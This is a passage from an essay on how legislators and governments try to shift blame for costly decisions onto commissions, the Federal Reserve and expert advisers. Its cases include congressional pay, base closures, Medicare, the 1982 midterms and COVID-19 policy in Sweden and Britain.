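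Congress usually blocks the raise with a clause in a large spending bill, often without a separate vote, so the freeze is also hard to trace to individual members. Letting the raise through is riskier. In September 2003 the House voted 240 to 173 to bar unrelated amendments to a spending bill that did not mention members' pay. One of those amendments might have blocked the next pay adjustment, so some newspapers reported that members had voted to accept a raise. Making raises automatic does little to protect legislators from blame if journalists can find a procedural vote and treat it as a vote on the raise.

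Kane, in *Congress could get a healthy pay raise, courtesy of the courts*, reports that many members privately think they deserve higher pay but are too afraid of voters to allow it. Representative Rick Crawford of Arkansas joined a lawsuit in 2024 to recover the blocked pay adjustments, and his opponent attacked him for it. Crawford still won by almost 50 percentage points, about the same margin as two years earlier. Kane takes this as a sign that members who stay in touch with their constituents can defend higher pay. He may be right, but a member with a lead that large can take unpopular positions with little risk, and the strongest objections to a raise come from members in closely fought districts.

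The lawsuit could succeed where the commission failed, by giving members a raise that nobody in Congress voted for. The Twenty-seventh Amendment, ratified in 1992, bars any law "varying" members' pay from taking effect until after an election. Roll Call's *Judge weighs in on lawmaker cost of living case* (2026) reports that Judge Eric Bruggink of the US Court of Federal Claims found in May 2026 that this covers the laws Congress passes to block its own raises. If higher courts agree, some members could collect several hundred thousand dollars in back pay, and an ordinary member's salary could eventually rise above $250,000.

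Bruggink has shown his discomfort with this, asking at a hearing, "We have to rescue Congress, in effect?" The government's lawyer pointed out that members who wanted the raises "just have to do nothing". The opinion is preliminary, and The Daily Beast's *Lawmakers in Line for Big Pay Rise After Court Battle* quotes an expert who does not expect it to change anyone's next paycheck.

Members of Congress may not need to block their 2027 pay adjustment. MeriTalk's *Trump Freezes 2027 Civilian Federal Pay, Carves Out Law Enforcement Increase* reports that in August 2026 President Trump announced a freeze on basic pay for most civilian federal employees. If the freeze takes effect, the 1994 cap should hold members' increase at zero.

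### Where legislators cannot say no

Congress could always overrule its pay commission, so opponents could always demand that it do so. Some US states have the same problem. In Idaho, a citizens' committee sets legislators' pay, but the legislature can reject the figure. When the committee approved a raise, an activist group ran advertisements calling any legislator who would not reject it a "traitor", according to the Gem State Chronicle's *Idaho legislators get pay increase, with a catch*. In Kansas, legislators are due a 4.4 percent raise in January 2027 under a system designed by a compensation committee, but they had granted other state employees 1 percent. KSAL's *Legislature Leaders Balk at Shrinking Salary Hike* reports that legislative leaders split 3 to 3 on a proposal to cut their own raise to match, so the 4.4 percent raise stayed in place. The three who voted no are now on record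 as having kept it, although one said he was worried about the legality of interfering.

Britain went further in removing legislators' choice over their own pay. After a scandal over members' expenses in 2009, Parliament created the Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA), which has set the pay of members of Parliament since 2011. MPs do not vote on its decisions and could overturn one only by changing the law. In 2015, IPSA raised their salaries by about 10 percent, from £67,060 to £74,000, while the government was limiting most public-sector raises to 1 percent. The raise went ahead even though the main party leaders had objected to the plan.

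Party leaders could oppose the raise but not stop it, much as members of Congress could oppose a base closure that a commission had decided on. The cases differ because an MP who objects to a raise still receives it. Many MPs promised the extra money to charity, which suggests they did not expect voters to accept the explanation that IPSA had made the decision.

IPSA (2026) set MPs' salary at £98,599 from April 2026, a 5 percent increase, and aims to reach about £110,000 by the end of the current parliament. It justified this by comparing MPs with senior public servants and with legislators in similar democracies. PoliticsHome's *Parliamentary Staff Furious Over MPs Getting Bigger Pay Award* (2026) reports that MPs' own employees were angry at getting a smaller raise. In a report correcting common misunderstandings about MPs' pay, IPSA stresses that MPs do not set it themselves. The need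 to explain this suggests that MPs still get some of the blame.

Washington State shows more clearly what angry voters do. Since the late 1980s, a Citizens' Commission on Salaries for Elected Officials has set the pay of the state's legislators, governor and judges. Ten of its 17 members are voters picked at random, one from each congressional district, and legislative leaders choose the other seven. Only voters, not legislators, can reject its decisions, and they must first collect enough signatures to force a referendum (154,455 in 2025).

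In May 2015 the commission approved an 11 percent raise for legislators, their first since 2008. Jenkins (2015), in *Washington Lawmakers Take Heat After Commission Approves 11 Percent Pay Raise*, found that legislators distanced themselves from the raise the next day, after angry messages filled their inboxes. They had not voted on it, and State Senator Bruce Dammeier complained that the system was "supposed to insulate legislators". He said he would not take the money until the budget settled the pay of teachers and state employees.

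Most of the complaints that Senator Christine Rolfes received came from school employees who had gone six years without a cost-of-living increase, and legislators did control the budget that paid them. Some voters probably misunderstood who had set the legislators' 11 percent raise, but a voter could know that the commission had set it and still resent the legislature for giving school employees nothing. The commission could take responsibility for legislators' pay, but not for the contrast with everyone else's. Rolfes called the anger justifiable.

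The same thing happened ten years later, when the commission awarded legislators a 16 percent raise over two years. The Herald, a newspaper in Everett, told readers who were "reaching for pitchforks and torches" that this was not the legislators' doing. That was strictly true, but *Washington governor, AG and state lawmakers get 7% pay hikes* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that current and former legislators, along with the lieutenant governor, had urged the commission to raise legislators' pay. Senator Yasmin Trudeau, for example, argued that low salaries keep working parents and young people out of office. She may well be right, but when officials lobby for a raise, opponents can trace it back to them even if they had no vote.

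*Citizen panel rejects pay hike for WA governor* (Cornfield, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the commission recommended no raise for the governor or attorney general for the next two years and a 4 percent raise for legislators. State workers had just gone without raises (KIRO 7, *Gov. Bob Ferguson’s salary frozen for 2 years*, 2026). If that influenced the commissioners, they were responding to the same comparison that people had made in many emails to legislators in 2015.

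Angry emails and a newspaper's reassurances show that legislators still got some of the blame. They might have got far more if they had voted for the raises themselves, but none of this evidence measures how much blame the commission diverted from them. The effect on pay is much easier to see. Washington's legislators earned $42,106 before the 2015 decision and earn $72,494 now, an increase of 72 percent. Over the same period, members of Congress, who can block their own raises and are afraid to let them through, have had no increase.

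## What changes when the costs fall on everyone

Base closures hurt a few districts badly, while the pay raise Congress tried to give itself in 1989 offended voters in nearly all of them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by how widely their effects are spread. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored this approach in the final chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it more fully in the conclusion of a 1980 book on regulation. He edited that book after sending students into government agencies to test economists' theories of how regulators behave.

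Wilson asked whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a small group or a large one. The combinations produce four kinds of politics, shown here with examples from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes |
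| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client politics | Work on rivers and harbours |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases |

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that Wilson was classifying changes in policy. One programme can therefore appear in two rows. Building an unneeded base is client politics, because one town gains a lot and the cost is spread thinly over all taxpayers. Closing it is entrepreneurial politics, because the town loses a lot and each taxpayer gains only a little. Somebody then has to take up the cause of the taxpayers, who each have little at stake, as Dick Armey did when he proposed the base-closure commission.

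Legislators also care about where the losers live. A pay cut for nurses has concentrated costs in Wilson's sense because it falls on one occupation, but there are nurses in every district. Costs are therefore concentrated if they fall heavily on a few districts or groups, and broad if they are spread over most districts or most of the public. The number of districts affected matters most for a commission.

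### Counting the members who lose nothing

Suppose a commission's list hurts 30 of the 435 House districts. The other 405 members are the unaffected majority, because their constituents lose nothing. If everyone votes, rejecting the list takes 218 votes, so the 30 members whose districts are hurt must win over 188 of their 405 colleagues. Those colleagues have little reason to help, since the next list might include their districts.

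The longer the list, the easier it is for members whose districts lose something to block the measure. If 200 districts are on the list, their members need only 18 more votes for a House majority. If every district loses something, there is no unaffected majority, and a member who lets the measure through cannot tell her voters that only other districts were hurt. The package rule also stops helping, because members whose districts are already on the list have little to fear from a new one.

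A default rule can still save a broad measure if the president supports it. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so 146 members of the House or 34 senators could block the override. But they would have to vote, on the record, to let their own constituents bear a loss. Members from safe seats might do that for a president of their own party, but others seem much less likely to.

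### When a broad loss is too small to notice

A good argument on the other side is that spreading a cost makes it smaller for each person. Suppose a measure costs $4.35 billion. If 30 districts of about 760,000 people each bear the cost, the average resident loses about $190. If all 435 districts share it equally, the average resident loses about $13 and may never find out about the loss.

Like Twight, Hetzel (1986), in *A Congressional Mandate for Monetary Policy*, uses trade barriers as his example of a loss too small and well hidden for voters to notice. Congress therefore doesn't need someone else to take the blame when it sets a tariff. McCubbins argues in *Abdication or Delegation?* that diffuse groups that take no part in an agency's proceedings are much less likely to become an electoral force than groups that do, so legislators risk little by ignoring them.

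Spreading a loss across everyone therefore leaves no colleagues who can safely support the measure, but it also makes each voter less likely to be angry. The second effect is stronger when losses are small and hard to trace. It can fail even then, as in 1989, when opponents of the congressional pay raise stirred up public anger over about ten cents per person. It offers no protection when losses are both broad and heavy, such as those from a deep recession or pandemic restrictions.

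### Social Security, the deficit and Medicare

Much of commissions' reputation for imposing broad costs comes from the 1983 rescue of Social Security, the federal pension programme. The programme paid about 36 million people and taxed most workers, so any repair would hurt somebody in every district. Officials expected that by July 1983 it would no longer have enough money to pay pensions on time. People often credit the rescue to the advisory commission that President Reagan had set up in December 1981 under the economist Alan Greenspan.

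Kenneth Mayer, cited earlier on the base closures, thinks this gives the Greenspan Commission too much credit. He says that it deadlocked, and that White House officials, congressional leaders and a few of the commissioners negotiated the reforms separately. Most of the commissioners then endorsed the result.

Congress still had to vote for the commission's plan. The law delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, made better-off pensioners pay tax on part of their benefits, and brought forward payroll tax increases. The House even voted, by 228 to 202, to raise the full pension age from 65 to 67, a painful change on which the commissioners had not agreed.

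Most of the protection members had from blame came from outside the commission. Leaders of both parties backed the deal, which made it hard for either party to attack the other over it. Weaver calls this strategy "circling the wagons". Doing nothing would have meant late pension cheques that summer, which voters would have noticed. The higher pension age affected nobody until 2000, when many of the members who voted for it had already left Congress.

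Voters probably didn't simply approve of the Social Security rescue. Auxier reports in *Reagan's Recession*, a review of old polls for the Pew Research Center, that in the summer of 1983, 82 percent of Americans disapproved of cutting programmes such as Social Security and Medicare to reduce the deficit, and 78 percent disapproved of raising taxes. Congress had just done some of both to Social Security. The question was about the federal deficit, not the pension fund, so people may have made an exception for the rescue, but the poll gives some idea of what members of Congress feared.

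Congress tried something closer to a binding rule for the budget as a whole. The Gramm-Rudman law of 1985 set deficit targets that fell to zero in 1991. If Congress missed a target, automatic cuts would fall on most programmes without anyone having to vote for a particular cut. Social Security and some other programmes were exempt. The columnist George Will objected that such a rule treats passenger train subsidies as equal in value to programmes for disabled babies.

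The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, went ahead in 1986, but after that the targets would have required much larger ones. According to Mayer, members of Congress responded by postponing the targets for a few years, leaving some programmes out of the calculation, and then raising the targets. The original target for the 1990 deficit was $36 billion, and the actual deficit was $221 billion. Congress replaced the system that year.

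This fits the count of districts well. Almost every member had constituents who would lose from the automatic cuts, so no large group had a reason to defend the cuts. But Gramm-Rudman also relied on a formula, so unlike with a base-closure list, there was no commissioner to blame. That difference may matter as much. The Zurich experiment with a die suggests that such a mechanism gives less protection from blame than delegating to a person, and Congress had written the formula itself.

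On paper, the Medicare payment board was a better test. The health care law that President Obama signed in 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board. The president would choose its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. If spending per person in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, was projected to grow faster than a set rate, the board would propose savings. Despite the word "advisory" in the board's name, its proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress passed an alternative that saved as much.

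No president ever nominated anyone to the board, so it never had any members. Medicare spending also grew more slowly than people had feared and never triggered the procedure. In November 2017 the House voted 307 to 111 to abolish the board, and Congress abolished it in a budget law the following February.

The Independent Payment Advisory Board attracted a great deal of blame even though it never met or cut anything. The law barred it from rationing care, raising premiums or reducing benefits, so its main option was to cut what Medicare pays doctors, hospitals and drug companies. Opponents nonetheless called it a rationing board, and some called it a "death panel", a phrase Sarah Palin had first used about other parts of the plan. In a 2012 presidential debate, Mitt Romney attacked Obama for creating an unelected board that he said would tell people what treatments they could have. Romney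 blamed Obama because he had signed the law, and the board's independence made the attack more effective.

Mayer argues that uncertainty helped Congress agree to the base-closure commission, since nobody yet knew whose bases would close. Uncertainty seems to have had the opposite effect on Medicare. When a list will hurt only a few places, most people can assume theirs won't be on it. But any of Medicare's roughly 50 million members could imagine the board refusing to pay for their treatment, and the board hadn't made any decisions that could prove them wrong.

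Besides public fear, opposition from doctors and other providers probably contributed to the board's failure. They stood to lose directly from lower payments, and their organisations lobbied hard for repeal. Their losses were concentrated in a few occupations, like those of the nurses in the earlier example, but there were providers and patients in every district, which made them harder to isolate than a town with a base.

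Other commissions that dealt with widely shared costs had less power and did no better. In the 1990s, commissions on Medicare and on federal benefits as a whole made proposals that had no force unless Congress enacted them. The Senate voted 63 to 36 to set aside even a nonbinding resolution containing one commission's main ideas.

### The central bank as scapegoat

These cases suggest that legislators can't rely on delegation to impose broad costs, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has imposed some of the broadest in American history. The Fed influences interest rates, which in turn affect inflation and employment. Hetzel quotes Senator Jim Sasser as saying that monetary policy "profoundly affects every citizen of this country."

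Prices were rising by more than 11 percent a year when Paul Volcker became the Fed's chairman in August 1979. That October, he and his colleagues decided to focus on limiting the growth of the money supply and let interest rates move much more freely. The economist Edward Kane's *Selecting Monetary Targets in a Changing Financial Environment* (1982) lists the ranges they allowed for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, which were 11.5 to 15.5 percent in October 1979 and 13 to 20 percent the following March. Inflation eventually fell, but the country went through two recessions, and unemployment reached 10.8 percent in December 1982.

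Hardly anyone liked the high interest rates. Kane made a table of how different groups felt about them in mid-1982, which he describes as conjecture based on what each group was saying in the financial press. Home builders and savings institutions greatly disliked them. Most members of Congress, consumers and organised labour disliked them less strongly. He thought everyone on his list would have preferred a policy of lowering rates at once, except the president and a minority of economists and legislators who believed in controlling the money supply.

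Kane called his explanation for why Congress put up with this the "scapegoat theory of the Fed". In his view, the Fed has "just enough autonomy to serve as a plausible scapegoat for elected politicians". Elected officials who give the Fed discretion in advance can blame it afterwards. They would share responsibility for the results if they approved a detailed plan for interest rates, but a vague plan lets them wait to see what happens before choosing which policies to support.

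Kane argues that central bankers accept this role because even limited independence brings them prestige and satisfaction. They work to keep that independence, and take particular care to stay on good terms with the president, who can veto any bill that would reduce their powers.

Fed officials also avoided blame by making their decisions harder to trace, much as a legislature does when it delegates. They emphasized a target for the money supply, which meant little to most people, over one for interest rates, which would have shown anyone with an expensive mortgage whom to be angry with. Henry Wallich, one of the Fed's governors, said in 1980 that paying less attention to interest-rate targets had made it politically easier to push rates "as high as was necessary".

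Hetzel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, accepted Kane's basic idea and tried to explain why Congress treats interest rates so differently from tariffs. Members would like credit for low rates, which please builders, farmers and small businesses. But holding rates down eventually causes inflation, which everyone can see. If Congress ordered low rates by law, voters would in time connect the order with the inflation. Members therefore do better by demanding low rates in speeches and leaving the Fed to decide.

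Hetzel also considers two simpler explanations for why Congress gives the Fed so little guidance. One is that monetary policy is too technical for legislators, but he points out that they deal with pollution and disarmament, and could hire staff who understand money. The other is that the country disagrees about what monetary policy should achieve. Hetzel replies that this disagreement is why Congress finds it convenient to give no clear instructions. That seems right, but it also means that blame avoidance and honest disagreement would be hard to tell apart from outside.

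Both Kane and Hetzel probably understated how much Congress had decided. Nelson (2026), in *The Practice of U.S. Monetary Policy Independence from Martin to Greenspan*, points out that a 1977 law gives the Fed the goals of maximum employment and stable prices. He lists 22 common errors about the Fed's independence, including the claim that no law specifies its goals. But the two goals can conflict for years at a time, as they did after 1979, and Congress left Volcker to decide how many jobs to sacrifice for lower inflation.

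Some recent scholars agree with Kane about the motive. In Mercatus Center's *Sarah Binder and Mark Spindel on Fed History*, the political scientist Sarah Binder says that Congress "needs someone to blame" when the economy does badly. None of this shows that Congress actually escapes blame. The best evidence on that is the election of November 1982, when unemployment was close to its peak.

### Who paid in 1982

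Voters punished the Republicans, who held the presidency and the Senate, in the 1982 midterms. According to the Center for Politics, the party lost 26 seats in the House, where it was already in the minority, and lost the national House vote by 12 percentage points. It gained a Senate seat but had eight fewer governors than after the 1980 election. The Orlando Sentinel reported just after the vote that only three House Democrats had lost their seats.

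Voters had been blaming the president for some time. In September 1982, according to Auxier, 54 percent said Reagan's policies had made their own finances worse, while 34 percent said the policies had improved them. Half agreed with the Democrats that high unemployment and budget deficits were signs that Reagan had failed, while 43 percent agreed with him that his programme needed more time. His approval rating had dropped to 42 percent by that summer and fell to 35 percent in early 1983.

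These polls included no questions about the Fed, so they can't show how much blame it received. In very different circumstances, Issues & Insights (2022) asked 826 people who believed that the United States was in a recession what had caused it, and let them choose several answers. Fifty-three percent named President Biden and Congress, and 28 percent named Federal Reserve policy. Republicans were far more likely than Democrats to blame Biden and Congress, so the answers partly reflect which party people supported. Still, if the Fed exists to take the blame for politicians, people should have named it more than about half as often as they named Biden and Congress.

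In the summer of 1982, members of Congress introduced numerous bills to make the Fed lower interest rates. Hetzel notes that the effort soon faded, partly because rates fell on their own, but mainly because Democrats concluded that it was more useful to blame high rates on the Republican administration than on the Fed, which they couldn't run against in an election.

Groups suffering from high interest rates also ran advertisements that targeted Congress as well as the Fed. Kane reproduces two, which told readers to write to both Volcker and their members of Congress.

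Kane's theory better explains the experience of House Democrats. Congress had given the Fed its powers, and Democrats had controlled the House for decades, yet voters hardly punished them and blamed the president's party, not the Fed. This is Arnold's cruder kind of voting, which requires no tracing. In 1982, the political scientists Jacobson and Kernell noted that earlier research had found congressional elections highly responsive to national conditions.

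Some of the Republicans who lost had even less to do with the high rates than their colleagues. Fascinating Politics' *The 1982 Midterms* (2026), a post on a history blog, counts 14 who were first elected in 1980, a year after Volcker changed course. A commission could not have protected them by making the decision harder to trace, because voters were not tracing it.

The Republicans might well have lost more seats if Congress had voted for high interest rates itself. At least one political scientist, going by the state of the economy, bet before the election that they would lose 45. But the Center for Politics gives several other reasons the losses were not larger, including strong candidates, plenty of money, and the shift of 17 House seats, mostly from regions that leaned Democratic to regions that leaned Republican. It would be hard to separate the Fed's effect from these.

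Reagan also did little to blame the Fed. He said in early 1982 that he had confidence in its announced policies, and a columnist quoted in Equitable Growth's *What Was Going on Between the White House and the Federal Reserve* argues that few other presidents would have been so patient. Reagan's open support for Volcker made it easier for voters to hold the president responsible. He nominated Volcker for a second term in 1983, and the Senate confirmed him by 84 votes to 16, which suggests that neither Reagan nor most senators were treating Volcker as a scapegoat. A president who had attacked the Fed from the start might have escaped more of the damage, but he would then have had to explain why he did not try to change its policy.

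### Does Congress delegate less when the question is broader?

Mayer cites Mathew McCubbins and others for the claim that Congress gives an agent less power as the agent's responsibilities grow broader. Congress might let a commission decide which of two air bases to close, but it is much less likely to let one choose between subsidies for public transport and a pay raise for soldiers, because members can't predict what they would be giving up. Mayer concludes that a binding commission works best when it handles a single, well-defined subject and people already agree on the goal.

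The Medicare board and the weak commissions of the 1990s fit this claim, but some of Mayer's other examples do not. By the early 1990s, legislators had proposed commissions on the base-closure model to close agricultural extension offices, which advise farmers, and little-used railway stations. The costs of these narrow measures would have been concentrated in a few districts, but nothing significant came of these proposals either. Perhaps the savings were too small to justify the effort, which would suggest that widespread costs are only one of several things that stop Congress from delegating.

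The Fed looks like a much larger exception, since a few officials can cause a recession that affects the whole country. Part of the difficulty is that "broad" can describe how many people a decision affects or how many kinds of decision an agent can make. The Fed's decisions affect nearly everyone, but it has only a few tools for monetary policy, and it cannot cut pensions or decide which roads to build. If McCubbins and Mayer mean the range of decisions, the Fed is less of an exception than it seems.

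This does not support Mayer's condition that people should agree about the goal. Nearly everyone in 1982 wanted lower inflation, but they disagreed bitterly about how much unemployment to accept to get it. The Fed acted despite this disagreement, and Congress allowed it to.

Congress could leave interest rates to the Fed in part because it had kept so much control over the Fed itself. It can rewrite the law that governs the Fed, and members make the chairman testify regularly and use the hearings to complain about interest rates. Brookings (2016) describes legislators trying to protect the Fed from political pressure while also holding it to account, and quotes Ben Bernanke's advice to his successor as chair that "Congress is our boss". Members who dislike an interest rate can keep pressing for a change, whereas a decision under the base-closure rules was final after 45 days.

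This control is hard to use, though. McCubbins explains that an agency can often keep its policy by pleasing just one chamber or the president. So Reagan's support protected Volcker from the 1982 bills, just as a president's approval protected a list of bases to close.

The other important difference is when Congress gave the Fed its power. According to Nelson, the main laws on how the Fed makes decisions were passed between 1913 and 1935. Congress didn't have to vote in 1979 to let Volcker raise interest rates to 20 percent, and such a vote would probably have failed. Members only had to leave the existing laws alone, and those who wanted to change them had to find the votes. A new commission with the same power over the economy would first have to get through Congress, while its opponents could tell every voter what it might do to them.

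## Who was blamed for pandemic restrictions set on expert advice

Governments imposed COVID-19 restrictions quickly, and nearly everyone lost income, schooling or freedom as a result. Governments justified the restrictions with scientific advice that few voters could check, so politicians who wanted to avoid blame for a painful decision could point to medical experts. *The Role of Experts in the Covid-19 Pandemic* argues that leaders who appeal to experts are, at least at first sight, relieved of responsibility for choices that prove unpopular or ineffective.

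A government can delegate a decision to experts, or it can make the decision itself and tell the public that it is following their advice. In the second case, the experts have no power, and ministers can ignore some of the advice without saying so. One German adviser said in *There Is No One Truth*, an interview study of COVID-19 advisory committees, "I also don't have to take responsibility for what I advise, like a politician". Policymakers in the state of Thuringia were also free to depart from their committee's advice, but they sometimes had to justify doing so, which gave the committee slightly more influence.

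Sweden came fairly close to delegating its response to the virus. British ministers kept the decisions and cited advice.

### Sweden's Public Health Agency

Swedish government agencies have considerable autonomy, and for most of 2020 the Public Health Agency led the country's efforts to control the disease. It relied mainly on recommendations that it expected people to follow voluntarily. The government still issued binding regulations, but when the agency asked for one, the government usually issued it quickly.

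The official inquiry, the Coronavirus Commission (2022), approved of Sweden's voluntary approach and noted that the country had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021. But Sweden's death rate had at times been among the highest in Europe in the spring of 2020, and the commission concluded that the country had done too little, too late. It thought Sweden should have temporarily closed restaurants, shopping centres and similar indoor places in mid-March 2020, and found it "remarkable" that the authorities took until March 29 to limit public gatherings to 50 people.

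The commission held the agency's former director-general responsible for recommending measures that were limited and late. But it said the government "cannot avoid ultimate responsibility", because ministers had accepted the agency's assessments largely uncritically until late autumn and had not told it to change course. It criticised them for depending on one agency, and ultimately on one person's judgement, when scientists disagreed. It did not accuse the government of abdicating, since ministers and officials had discussed the crisis constantly. It also pointed out that citizens cannot hold an agency to account as they can a government.

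Several ministers had pointed to the agencies' autonomy, but the commission replied that the government can exercise "quite far-reaching control" over agencies and could have overcome the obstacles. By this reasoning, politicians who keep the power to overrule a delegate are also responsible for not using it. The Local reports that the health minister, Lena Hallengren, rejected criticism that the government had relied too heavily on the agency's expertise.

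Responsibility was also unclear at lower levels of government. According to The Local's *What's the Coronavirus Commission?*, an earlier report by the commission described disease control as so fragmented that it was hard to tell who was responsible. For example, Sweden's regions argued with the central government about who should pay for testing, and large-scale testing did not begin until the first wave was over.

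Some of this looks like blame avoidance. The government took charge of economic support from the start and set aside more than 300 billion kronor for pandemic measures in 2020, though it used only half. Politicians were therefore taking the lead on handing out money while following the agency on restrictions. But the agency favoured light restrictions, so for most of the year there was little hardship to blame it for. When ministers wanted tougher rules in late autumn, they banned alcohol sales in restaurants and limited public gatherings to eight people without waiting for the agency to ask. If they had mainly wanted to avoid blame for restrictions, they would presumably have had the agency ask first.

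Euronews (2022) suggested that the commission's criticism could hurt the governing Social Democrats in that September's election. The party gained votes but lost office, and because the election was about so many other things, the result is weak evidence of whom Swedes blamed for the pandemic.

### British ministers and "the science"

British ministers took their scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Ministers made the decisions, but they often spoke as if this were a formality. Some version of the phrase "following the science" appeared in 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between March 17 and April 17, 2020, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decision-making (Hallett, 2025).

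Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated what to do. Ministers also had to weigh economic, social and practical concerns, and the scientists themselves often disagreed. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, told the inquiry that ministers had used the phrase as a "shield" to hide their part in unpalatable decisions. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought they had wanted to "slightly hide behind this at times". Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, denied that scientists bore too much responsibility, saying that politicians had considered their advice and then decided. Swann may be right about how ministers made decisions, but Hallett was criticising what they led the public to believe.

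Ministers did not always follow scientific advice. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that the government lifted most of England's restrictions on July 4, 2020, despite advice that this was high-risk. That September, Prime Minister Boris Johnson arranged a meeting with dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. It was not improper to hear other views, but ministers who can choose between experts can't claim that the experts made the decision for them.

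Voters had trouble checking the claim at first, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until May 29, 2020. It did not publish the economic advice ministers were also using. Citing advice was therefore more convenient for ministers than delegating. They kept control of every decision and could draw on the scientists' authority when it helped. But once the minutes were public, anyone could compare the scientists' advice with what ministers had done.

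Politicians elsewhere made similar claims. Fafard and Cassola (2023), in *Just following the science*, describe a study of national newspapers in Australia, Canada and the UK. They found that politicians, and sometimes critics of their policies, presented chief medical officers as the people making contentious decisions. Politicians first cited scientific advice to justify policy and later to fend off criticism. This is good evidence of what politicians were trying to do, but not of whether voters believed them.

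The inquiry criticised both ministers and their scientific advisers. It described the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" and said they should have imposed the first lockdown a week before March 23, 2020. Modelling suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports that the inquiry also criticised the health secretary, Matt Hancock, for unjustified assurances about his department's readiness, and his top official for failing to correct them. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiry found that scientists, including Vallance, were wrong to advise against an early lockdown.

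The UK Government's March 2026 response to the inquiry's report listed, among other failures, a failure "to turn scientific advice into coherent policy" (UK Government, 2026). The government could easily concede this because a different party had been in power during the pandemic.

### Whether voters blame politicians less

Experiments are a better guide than official inquiries to how voters react, because inquiries spend years deciding who ought to be held responsible, while voters have less time and may reach different conclusions. However, much of the experimental work measured support for restrictions rather than blame.

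In an experiment described by UC Santa Barbara, researchers told people in seven countries that a COVID-19 policy had the support of liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan scientists. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, one policy prioritised keeping case numbers down and another prioritised economic recovery. People backed policies that their own side's politicians endorsed, but support was highest when the endorsement came from a bipartisan coalition or neutral experts. Since a coalition of politicians could also win broad support, people may have been responding less to expertise than to the absence of partisan conflict. The leaders who rescued Social Security in 1983 protected one another in much the same way.

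Another experiment suggests that politicians can weaken the effect by presenting measures alongside experts. *Dangerous liaisons* reports an online experiment with adults in Lombardy, one of the regions the first wave hit hardest, as Italy began to relax its lockdown. According to Farjam, participants supported measures less when politicians and scientists presented them together than when scientists recommended them alone. British ministers held press conferences alongside scientists. If the Italian result also applies in Britain, ministers would have won more support for restrictions by leaving the announcements to the scientists, which is closer to how an independent commission works.

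But a voter can support a lockdown because a doctor recommended it and still blame the government when her restaurant goes bankrupt. Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2020) asked about blame more directly in *Is health politically irrelevant?* In April 2020, they surveyed 3,648 people in India, the UK and the US, gave some of them key facts about the pandemic, and then asked about the governing party and the government's responsibility. They expected the facts to change people's answers, but the results, reported in *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant* (2021), suggested that voters were unlikely to punish or reward politicians for how they managed the pandemic.

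They repeated the survey in the US three weeks before the 2020 election. Support for the incumbent was again the same whichever facts people saw, although respondents in general were more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread. People can apparently blame a government more without supporting it less, so politicians may gain less than they expect from shifting blame. However, everyone in these surveys had been living through the pandemic, so the facts may have told them little new. Party loyalty may also have weakened the facts' effect. Snow and Evans (2024), in *Partisanship in a Pandemic*, point out that a governing party's supporters may see its results more favourably, or hold it less responsible for bad ones.

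In the experiments by Miller and Reeves described earlier, leaders who claimed blame in a crisis kept more support than those who deflected it, which is also evidence against deflecting blame onto experts. This need not conflict with the finding that experts make a policy more popular, because a leader can cite experts in support of a restriction and still take responsibility for imposing it. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, tried something like this in April 2020, when she told the public that the science would "never be exact" and that her government would also have to make careful judgments.

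None of these experiments compared a government that delegated a decision to experts with one that only cited their advice. The evidence that experts can protect politicians from blame for a lockdown is therefore much weaker than politicians' frequent references to them suggest.

### A benefit nobody can see

The Pentagon could estimate the savings from closing a base from its running costs. The main benefit of a pandemic restriction is the illness and death it prevents, which is much harder to count. Suppose that 50,000 people would die without a lockdown and 10,000 die with one. Voters see 10,000 deaths and many closed shops, but the 40,000 prevented deaths can only be estimated by comparison with what would have happened without the lockdown. If the lockdown prevents even more deaths, the original warning looks even more exaggerated.

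In the autumn of 2020, Britain's disease modellers drafted scenarios of the worst that could realistically happen if the government imposed no new restrictions. The government used these scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When the worst case did not occur, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for getting their predictions wrong. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, recalled critics calling them "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers". But the scenarios assumed no lockdown, so what happened after one could not prove them wrong. The scientists' reputations suffered because ministers had presented the scenarios badly.

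Voters can hardly be expected to give politicians credit for what lockdowns achieved when even the two official inquiries disagree about how much that was. The British inquiry says lockdowns "undoubtedly saved lives", but the Swedish commission considered their effect "highly uncertain", because many countries with long or repeated lockdowns had done worse than Sweden.

Duch, Loewen and colleagues (2025), in *Governing in the face of a global crisis*, note, however, that people can judge their government's performance against that of others when a crisis affects many countries. Swedes, for example, could compare their death toll with those of the other Nordic countries, which had imposed stricter measures early. But such comparisons can only show people what precautions prevented if some countries take them in time and others do not.

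### Blame for doing too little

Members of Congress could safely do nothing about military bases, but doing nothing in a pandemic can be disastrous. The British inquiry mainly criticised the governments for waiting too long, and it rejected the argument that they had been wrong to impose the first lockdown at all. The Swedish commission also mostly criticised the authorities for what they had failed to do.

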